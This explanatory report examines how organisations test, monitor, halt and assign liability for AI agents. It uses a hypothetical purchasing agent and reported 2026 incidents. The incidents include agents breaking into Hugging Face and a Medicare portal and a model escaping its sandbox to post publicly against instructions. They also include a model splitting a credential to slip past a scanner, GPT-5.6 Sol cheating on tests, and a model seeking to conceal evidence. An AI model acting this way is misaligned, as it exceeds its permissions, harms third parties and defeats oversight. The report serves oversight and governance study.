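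Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned its agents were responsible only when it asked to have some credentials cancelled and found they were already void. Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations its models broke into, and neither had noticed anything.

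For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, someone needed a reason to stop it. The purchasing company could adopt the same rule, and its limit of ten payments a minute would cap wrong payments during those 30 minutes at 300.

### Making the stop work

In the incident of 20 September, monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert soon afterwards. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. In that time the purchasing agent could make 1,500 payments. A company that has never used its off-switch doesn't know whether it works, so it should test the switch when nothing is wrong.

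AISI stopped its agents faster, ending all the runs and isolating the machines within an hour of the alert. But shutting an agent down doesn't remove what it left behind. One of AISI's agents left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Similarly, if the purchasing company switches its agent off, it must also withdraw the agent's login and cancel any payments the agent has scheduled.

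Reversing completed actions can be harder than stopping new ones. In one of Anthropic's test runs, Claude published a malicious package in a public software library. The library's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems and exposed a security company's credentials. The company could change those credentials, but that would not undo the access Claude had already gained with them.

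An organisation can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If the purchasing company holds each payment for three hours before sending it to the bank, it could still cancel the wrong ones even if stopping the agent takes two and a half hours. The delay could break the promise to pay suppliers within hours, so the company might hold only payments to new suppliers and to changed bank accounts.

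### Affording the halt

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work after the July incidents. OpenAI first paused every run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. This method trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller-scale training and testing continued, as Fortune (2026) reports. The company restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

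OpenAI says the new security work used a lot of resources and greatly delayed its research. The only figure it gives is for monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review found suspicious records. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also reports a temporary halt in training. Anthropic said on 31 August that this halt lasted several weeks but applied only to its riskier training environments.

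OpenAI's second pause followed the September incident and lasted 11 days, until 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape from sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training. It will not resume training the model involved in the September incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company is also holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model meets its safety standards.

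The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can interrupt valuable research for days or weeks. They are much weaker evidence that a business can stop an agent it depends on, because they covered training, testing and internal use while customers kept using the companies' existing products. If the purchasing company switched off its agent for a day, 4,000 invoices would go unpaid, and a clerk who checked them properly would get through 40. The company could manage the halt only if it had kept enough trained staff to pay the suppliers who cannot wait, or had agreed longer payment terms with the rest.

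An organisation also has to decide when it is safe to restart. In July, OpenAI resumed its tests after repairing particular weaknesses, and the agents found others. In October it had better reason to restart, because it had spent the pause searching for ways an agent could get out, but it still judged its own readiness. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

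OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company has also kept part of the halt in place for now by keeping frontier training off the live internet.

The isolation is incomplete because staff still need some outside connections to run and monitor the work. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler says that physically disconnecting the data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he doubts that the extra security would justify the cost. OpenAI plans to keep training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but it hasn't specified what those safeguards would have to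 achieve.

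## Testing before release and monitoring in use

An organisation needs evidence that an agent is ready before giving it more access or less supervision. Most of that evidence comes from pre-release evaluation, in which a developer, a deployer or an outside tester gives the agent trial tasks before it starts real work. Some trials measure capability, such as whether the agent can match an invoice to an order. Others measure what the agent tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it holds or pays a suspicious invoice.

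Test results reliably predict the agent's later behaviour only if the tests resemble its work, it behaves the same way in both, and its failures appear before the test ends. Developers struggle to make tests realistic because they don't know what customers will build. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that users can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or add software that helps it pursue goals for longer. The company that built the purchasing agent's model may never have tested it with a connection to a bank.

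Short tests can miss harm that takes years to become visible. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire. If the agent is biased, the worst effects may become apparent only when someone compares hiring across many companies.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and a task succeeds only if every step is right. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing a task of *n* steps is 0.999 to the power *n*, shown in the second column of the table. The other two columns keep the same average error rate but each change one assumption.

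| Steps in the task | Independent errors, never corrected | Nine in ten errors corrected in time | All errors fall in one task in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.0% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 93.7% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| 4,000 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 90.0% |

An agent that can't correct its errors could make no more than about one in 50,000 steps if it is to complete a 1,000-step task 98% of the time. Correcting errors is often an easier way to improve the result than preventing them. A programming agent can run its code, see that it fails and try again. The purchasing agent can correct a misread bank account number only before the money is sent.

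The last column describes an agent that makes no errors on nine-tenths of tasks but gets 1% of steps wrong on the remaining tenth, perhaps because the invoices are in a language it reads badly. On 20-step tasks, it is almost indistinguishable from the agent in the second column. On 1,000-step tasks, it succeeds far more often than that agent, but it fails nearly every difficult task, making about ten errors in each.

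Correlated errors like these can also occur all at once. If 0.1% of 4,000 daily payments go wrong independently, the company makes about four wrong payments a day. If the errors are correlated, it could make 400 on one day in a hundred and none on the others, with the same average. A second copy of the model may not help much as a checker, because it is likely to share the misunderstanding.

The error rate may also rise as a task goes on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. If the agent's error rate doubled to 0.2% after the 500th step, and no errors were corrected, it would complete a 1,000-step task only 22% of the time. Short tests therefore can't establish how an agent will do on long tasks, even when their results are extrapolated correctly.

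### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Longer tests would help, but they are expensive to build, and a capable model may get around them. METR (2026) ran into the second problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

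GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it submitted interim work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

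METR usually scores attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Scoring those attempts as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Discarding them gives an estimate of 71 hours, but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The interval then runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

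The best way to score cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. A company buying the agent wants it to do the job as instructed, so a cheating attempt is a failure. Someone worried about what the model could do against its owner's wishes has more reason to count the attempt as a sign of ability, because finding and exploiting a fault takes skill. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

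The evaluation was also not fully independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information, so METR advises the public not to treat the work as formal oversight.

### Recognising a test

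A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models judged 746 records of conversations and agent work, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one test record and one real record chosen at random, the model would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

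The exact scores depend on how the researchers ask and on which model produced the real records, and Li and colleagues corrected for both. A larger uncertainty is whether models use this ability unprompted, because the study only asked them directly. Li and colleagues cite other experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising tests. The models' safety-related behaviour changed, which is some evidence that recognising a test affects how they behave.

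Some models say, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model made such remarks too often for the results to be reliable. Models may also recognise tests without mentioning them.

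A model that believes it is being tested may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic's agents attacked real companies that they took for part of a simulation. The purchasing company can make its own tests harder to recognise by copying real invoices, altering a few details, mixing the copies into the normal queue and blocking the payments at the bank.

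### Failures that appeared only in use

OpenAI's July 2026 account of long-running models describes a general-purpose model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had earlier disproved a mathematical conjecture. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, saw problematic behaviour that its evaluations had missed, and paused access.

In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitting its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it.

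In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. Each step could pass a check that looked at one action at a time, just as each payment could if someone split an invoice into three to avoid needing a director's signature.

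OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low-severity. One was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out.

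The account gives no counts, and replaying known failures can't show how the safeguards would handle new ones. OpenAI concludes that developers must combine tests with limited, monitored use. This conclusion suits a company that wants to put models to work early, but OpenAI's examples support it. Developers writing a fixed set of tests would have to anticipate that a model might spend an hour escaping a sandbox to follow the wrong set of instructions.

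### What monitoring can see

Chan and colleagues describe three ways to learn what agents do in use, including activity logs and real-time monitoring. Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct events afterwards. Real-time monitoring examines activity as it happens and can block it. It doesn't require a permanent record, just as a messaging service can delete abusive messages without storing everyone's chats. It works best for clear rules, such as spending limits, and for unusual patterns, but it can't catch harm that nobody could recognise at the time.

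An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's requests that shows the recipient that an AI agent is involved, and perhaps which one. It can link to details such as who operates the agent, which tools it has and how it did in tests. If the purchasing agent carried an identifier, the bank would know that the agent, not the clerk, had ordered a payment. The bank could also reject orders from agents that don't meet its security standards.

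No single party sees everything the purchasing agent does.

| Party | What it can see | What it may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company running the model | Requests to the model and its replies | Which requests belong to the same job, and whether an action had real effects |
| The purchasing company | Invoices, instructions, payments and its own logs | How the same model behaves for other customers |
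| The bank | Payment orders | The invoice behind an order and the agent's reasons for paying it |
| A regulator | What others report or hand over | Most other activity |

Chan and colleagues note that whoever runs a model can, in principle, see all its inputs and outputs. In practice, that may not be enough to understand what an agent is doing. Anthropic says it has "no reliable way" to link separate requests to its API into sessions, so it could see one request that reads an invoice and another that orders a payment without knowing they belong to the same job. The purchasing company could attach a job number to every request, but this would help only if its supplier had a way to use the number.

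This kind of monitoring misses agents that users run on their own hardware with downloadable models. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could help oversee very large deployments. Small deployments would remain hard to find. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support standards for identifiers while agents are still developing.

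Incident reporting lets organisations learn from what others have seen, though it covers only the problems people notice. For example, if several people told a regulator that an agent was running a financial scam, the regulator could use the agent's identifier to find the company operating it and ask that company to investigate or shut it down. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents during the June evaluation.

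### Volume and privacy

If the purchasing agent makes 100 tool calls to check each invoice and one to pay it, 4,000 payments a day produce 404,000 calls. A person reading one call per second would need 112 hours to get through them. *Governing AI Agents*, a January 2025 paper, notes that agents can record their own activity in more detail than people do, but that they operate at a speed and scale that traditional monitoring can't handle.

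OpenAI deals with the volume by checking most activity with little computation and investigating a small part closely. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, small programs called activation probes first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Another AI model reviews whatever they flag, along with a random 5% of what they don't. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the surrounding records and can run code to examine the evidence. Activity from frontier reinforcement learning runs and from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its programming agent, goes straight to the reviewing model.

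The random sample can reveal what the probes miss, but it works much better for repeated problems than for single events. It has only a 5% chance of including any one bad action. If the same kind of action happens 60 times, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one, although the reviewing model still has to recognise it.

OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident and found, with the benefit of hindsight, that the monitoring system could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

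More monitoring also means more surveillance. Chan and colleagues warn that, if agents do much of what people now do, records of agents' activity will also be records of their users' lives and businesses. The purchasing company's logs contain suppliers' prices and bank details, and the logs of an agent that handles email could expose much more. Governments or AI companies could abuse these records. Data protection law may also apply to them, and many business customers demand that AI companies keep no logs at all.

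Those demands conflict with the need to investigate harm that appears late. In 2024, Chan and colleagues noted that Google's "no-logging" arrangement kept records for 72 hours. If the purchasing company took three days to notice a fraudulent supplier, the AI company's records of the first payment might already be gone. The purchasing company should therefore keep its own log, ideally in storage that the agent can't edit. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more detail where the risk is higher and giving each party only what it needs. A regulator might receive only totals by default and have to justify a request for records that identify people.

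### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work, and monitors rely heavily on it. This reasoning can reveal what a model is trying to do. When OpenAI's long-running model disguised the credential, for example, it wrote that it was trying to get around the scanner. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

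A model can act on something it never writes in its reasoning. Training can make this worse, because a model penalised for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without mentioning it. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to penalise models in training for what they write in their reasoning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines also keep the automated graders used in training from seeing the reasoning.

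METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehavior. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't determine whether a model behaves better or is just better at evading monitors, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

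This makes a clean record hard to interpret, and METR's reassurance was limited. The attack on Hugging Face began 15 days after METR's report, and OpenAI took eight days to notice it. OpenAI has since given monitoring a larger role in its proposals for the industry. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company wants the first shared limit on more powerful systems to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

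The purchasing company has an easier problem because it can check what the agent did without trusting the agent's explanation. The bank statement shows where the money went, and the company can call the supplier to find out whether the invoice was real.

### Safety cases

Neither tests nor monitoring alone can justify much autonomy. A safety case combines them in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a list of test results, it must explain how each piece of evidence supports that claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries.

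*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four types of argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One is that the system is incapable of causing one, and another is that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one. METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research is an argument from incapability. Such arguments get weaker as models become more capable and harder to measure, so developers have to depend more on controls, including monitoring.

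The purchasing company could write a modest safety case for letting its agent pay established suppliers up to £5,000 without approval. The company might claim that the agent will pay no more than 1% of forged invoices. If it tests the agent on 300 realistic forgeries and the agent pays none, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, provided that future forgeries resemble those in the test.

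The company would use monitoring to check that this condition still holds. Criminals change their methods, so the company would keep adding new forgeries to the queue, ring a random sample of suppliers each week and investigate every complaint about a missing payment. The case would also include the bank's spending cap, which limits the loss if both the test and the monitoring fail. If the agent paid a forgery, the company would have to reconsider the claim.

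OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. Its training guidelines include tracking whether a model recognises tests, with thresholds that block further work. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (IT Home, a Chinese technology site) reports that several senior managers should review each case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

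OpenAI now ties safety approval for its research agents to a system that can stop them. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes this system, Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. When a person or system orders a stop, the model's output for that job ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests. This is a clear improvement on the shutdown that failed in September, although the people who approve the safety cases still work for the company that wants the research done.

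The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, so the purchasing company can't simply adopt OpenAI's argument. It also can't inspect much of its suppliers' evidence, since the AI Agent Index found no public information for more than half of the safety fields it checked. The company can ask for test results before it buys, but it still has to test the whole system with its own invoices and bank connection. If the supplier replaces the model, the company should repeat the test with 300 new forgeries before it lets the agent pay anyone without approval.

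## Who answers for what an agent does

Suppose a fraudster gets past the purchasing company's tests, limits and monitoring. He poses as an established supplier and asks for payment into a new bank account. The purchasing agent passes the request to a second agent, run by an outside firm that verifies bank details. The second agent accepts a forged letter and confirms the account. The clerk, who has seven seconds for each payment, releases the day's batch, including £8,000 to the fraudster.

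Attribution means knowing whose agent acted. Here the company's own agent ordered the payment, relying on an answer from another party's agent. Accountability means having to explain what happened and put it right, starting with the real supplier, who is still owed £8,000. Legal liability means having to pay for the loss. The three often fall on different parties. For example, a manager can explain a loss he could never repay, while an insurer can cover it even without an explanation.

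Holding a party responsible for an action works only if others can trace the action to that party, the party could have prevented it, and someone with enough money to pay damages backs the party. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) gives a similar list of what the law needs to function, and argues that important items on it are missing when AI agents act.

### Following the payment

| Party | Can others trace its part? | Could it have prevented the payment? | Could it cover the loss? |
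|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Yes, the release carries the clerk's name | Hardly, in seven seconds | No |
| Purchasing company (deployer) | Yes, through its own logs and the bank's | Yes, by delaying payments to changed accounts | Yes, unless the theft is very large |
| Agent vendor (also a deployer) | Partly, if it kept records of each software version | Yes, by making such a delay the default setting | Perhaps, but its contract may limit what it owes |
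| Model developer | Only as far as which model ran | Only by making the model warier in general | Yes, but its contract may exclude the claim |
| Verification firm | Only if the purchasing agent recorded which service it used | Yes, by ringing the supplier | Unknown |

Tracing gets harder when agents use other agents. An identifier could show the bank that an AI agent placed the order, but *How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the more basic problem that it may be unclear whether several models working together count as one agent or many. The cause of a harmful output may also be unclear, even when every party is known. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to Be Agents* that the same output could come from too little testing, from a risk the developer knowingly took, or from a deliberate trade-off to avoid something worse. Outsiders can rarely tell which without internal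 logs.

Although several parties could have prevented the payment, the clerk is the easiest to identify and had the least chance of stopping it.

A victim may have no one to collect from at the end of the chain, because a small verification firm could close before anyone sues it. Werbach proposes a register of agents whose top tier would require a surety bond, a third party's guarantee to pay if the registered party doesn't. Registration would be voluntary, with limited liability as the incentive. The limit could leave a victim worse off if the loss were much larger than the bond, although courts could lift it in cases of abuse.

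### What the law of agency offers

Courts have long applied the common law of agency to people who act for others. Under that law, a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. An employee who buys goods for a company is one example.

Actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do and whatever is needed to do it. Apparent authority covers what outsiders reasonably believe the agent may do because of how the principal has behaved. Suppose a company's buyer has agreed to surcharges for fast delivery all year, and the company has always paid them. If the manager privately forbids the next one and the buyer agrees to it anyway, the company probably still owes the money, because the supplier had good reason to rely on the buyer's word.

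The principal is also responsible for some of the harm an agent does. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, a principal is liable for wrongs that the agent commits within its actual authority or that the principal later endorses. The principal is also liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent. The negligence rule adapts well to AI, since a company can also be negligent in testing and supervising software.

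The *Restatement* recognises only people and bodies with legal capacity as agents, so an AI agent doesn't qualify. But a court might reach much the same result as agency law by treating the system as the deployer's instrument. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses Indian law, expects courts to do this and hold the deployer responsible for the system's actions, because the deployer configured the agent, gave it credentials and presented it to the public as acting on its behalf. This is a prediction, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that no established doctrine covers the failures of autonomous agents.

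If the prediction is right, the purchasing company couldn't escape a surcharge by saying that its software had agreed to it. The prediction is less helpful on who should pay for the £8,000, because the company is the victim. Most of the debate also assumes common law. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) criticises it for leaving out civil-law countries, which include most of the EU.

### Where the comparison fails

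The fullest study of the comparison is *Governing AI Agents* by Kolt (2026), a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He uses agency law to describe the problems AI agents create, without claiming that law applies to them directly. He argues that the usual ways of controlling an agent depend on the agent being human.

An employee who carelessly pays a fraudster may be fired, sued or discredited, and that risk encourages care. An AI agent can't be sued and has nothing of its own to lose. Kolt warns that training an agent to value money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to control, and that an agent trained to value its freedom might resist being switched off. He adds that agents often fail because they lack competence, which punishment wouldn't fix. Incompetence doesn't explain every failure, though, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke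 clear instructions.

Under agency law, a company might reduce its liability for an agent's wrongs by supervising the agent less, because liability depends partly on how much control the principal exercises. Kolt prefers to allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. By that standard, the clerk should not be liable for the £8,000. The purchasing company and the verification firm are the strongest candidates, followed closely by the vendor.

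A human agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The AI purchasing agent can't take on that responsibility when it subcontracts to the verification firm, so the company may struggle to recover its losses unless it has its own contract with the firm. The company could avoid this by letting its agent use only services whose terms the company has already agreed to.

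Kolt's critics disagree with him in different directions. Cheong and colleagues think the comparison fails more completely than he says, because the developer, the vendor and the company all shape the agent's behaviour and no single principal controls it. They also doubt that courts could treat an AI provider like an employer, who is liable for what employees do within the scope of their employment. To decide what falls within that scope, courts consider whether the conduct was foreseeable and whether it served personal ends, but an AI agent has no personal ends. This second objection is easier to overcome, because a legislature could make a party liable without that test. Cheong and colleagues also accept the underlying idea that liability should rest with whoever can best manage the risk.

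Eliza Mik, reviewing Kolt's article for Jotwell, objects that AI agents are simply software and that Kolt doesn't explain when a tool becomes an actor. Software often comes "as is", with few guarantees, and she argues that users must understand the risks. On that view, a company that gave a program access to its bank account would have little basis to complain about what the program did with the money. Her argument is persuasive for a business that chose its own settings, but much less so for a supplier or customer who never agreed to deal with an agent.

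Desai (2026) argues that software engineering can address several of the legal concerns, perhaps constraining AI agents more strongly than the law constrains human ones. For example, a limit enforced by the bank blocks a payment, whereas the threat of dismissal only discourages an employee from making it. Such limits make up for some of the missing deterrence, but only for conduct that somebody thought to block.

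Making an AI agent a legal person would not ensure that someone answers for what it does. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose paper is summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that corporations and other non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders. Courts can find those people, question them, prosecute them and have them replaced. An AI agent may have no such person behind it, and giving it legal status would not provide one.

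### Fault and strict liability

Under fault-based liability, an injured person has to show that someone was careless. If the purchasing company sued its vendor, it might have to prove that a careful vendor would have delayed payments to changed accounts. That is hard to prove for a new kind of product with no settled professional standard. The company may also have to show that the harm was foreseeable, and Kolt questions whether that requirement suits agents whose behaviour is so unpredictable.

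Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. For products, the claimant has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Strict liability gives manufacturers a reason to prevent harm even when nobody could prove they were negligent, but applying it to everyone in the chain could penalise parties with little control over the result.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), imposes strict liability for defective software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (the original text said "after 9 December", which the EU corrected in May). Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules. An agent sold in 2025 could therefore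 come under the new rules if its vendor substantially modified it in 2027.

The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the Directive covers AI systems, including those supplied as online services, and treats their providers as manufacturers. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. These powers would help with the missing logs that Cheong and colleagues describe. Manufacturers also can't use the defence that a defect arose after the sale if it came from a software update or the lack of a necessary safety update.

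But the purchasing company couldn't claim under the Directive, because only natural persons (individual people) can. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover a company's lost £8,000. If a personal assistant agent wiped its owner's family photographs, she might have a claim, provided that she could show the product was defective or a court presumed it was.

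Member states also have to write the Directive into national law, and by June only Hungary had done so. Five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft.

A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have dealt with gaps in ordinary liability rules. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, leaving those gaps to national law (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). For losses between businesses, the contract will often matter most. The purchasing company's best chance to settle who bears the loss from a wrong payment is before it signs with the vendor.

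### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The case shows what can go wrong even when responsibility is easy to assign. OpenAI had built the model, was running it internally and had set its task, so responsibility wasn't divided among several companies. OpenAI could also pay for any damage.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from another government body and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent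 had accessed patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of past runs. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email about 35 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

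The email came 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had no record of what its agent had done, which was mainly a failure of monitoring. The company then knew for at least 29 days without telling the government, a failure of accountability that it could have avoided without better technology.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had delayed informing those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but conceded that it should have told them much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue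 agents by Australian inquiry*.

That last concession matters most for attribution because Services Australia couldn't hold anyone responsible for a break-in it hadn't noticed. It depended on OpenAI, the company with the most to lose from disclosure, to report the break-in. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties even when it had only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. This is an improvement, but it is still voluntary. The Australian government was considering whether to make reporting mandatory, which OpenAI said it would support, and whether the breach had broken Australian law.

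### Naming someone who can't follow the work

Many organisations respond to doubts about agents by naming a person responsible for each one, and governments such as Singapore's insist that the organisation remains accountable. But no one at the purchasing company can follow 4,000 payments a day, and the named person can't rely on the agent's account of what it did. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names when it had only removed them from one file. The names were still in its working context, and the agent didn't distinguish between the two kinds of memory.

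Naming the clerk would therefore achieve very little. The clerk can't check the payments, change the spending cap or switch verification firms. Naming the clerk could even do harm, because managers with someone to blame have less reason to fix the process.

Naming the purchasing manager is more useful, even though he can't follow the payments either. He can decide how many payments the agent makes, which accounts it may pay and how many staff investigate doubtful payments. Kwon was in a similar position in Sydney. Nobody expected him to have watched the agent, but he could explain why the company had waited and commit the company to notifying people sooner.

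If the manager is answerable and fears blame for errors he couldn't have foreseen, he may bring back approval of every payment just to have a signature on file. The company could instead judge him on the decisions he controls: whether he tested the spending cap, acted on warnings and told the supplier promptly about the missing £8,000. To answer for those, he needs records the agent can't alter and the authority to stop it without asking anyone else.

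## Granting autonomy in steps, under conditions set in advance

The purchasing manager has to decide when the agent may pay suppliers without the clerk. Several proposals would have him decide beforehand what evidence would justify giving the agent more autonomy and what failures would justify taking it away. After a few good months, the agent will have saved money and some clerks will have moved to other jobs, so if he relies on instinct then, almost any record may look good enough to him.

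### Permission levels and risk tiers

Staff at the oil company ExxonMobil designed one such scheme for their own agents. The scheme, described in *Separating Capability from Permission*, rates what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5.

| Level | Nickname | What the agent may do | At the purchasing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Carry out a single task when a person calls on it | Reads an invoice when the clerk asks |
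| A2 | Instructions on | Recommend actions that people then carry out | Suggests which invoices to pay |
| A3 | Eyes on | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or another safeguard | Prepares payments for the clerk to release |
| A4 | Mind on | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step | Pays matching invoices itself |
| A5 | Mind off | Make operational decisions under policies that people set beforehand | Also chooses suppliers and negotiates terms |

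Reviewers first assess an agent's capability, which limits how much autonomy it can have, so a C4 agent can't go above A4. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given the possible harm, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable for it. If the risk is unacceptable, they consider a lower level. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

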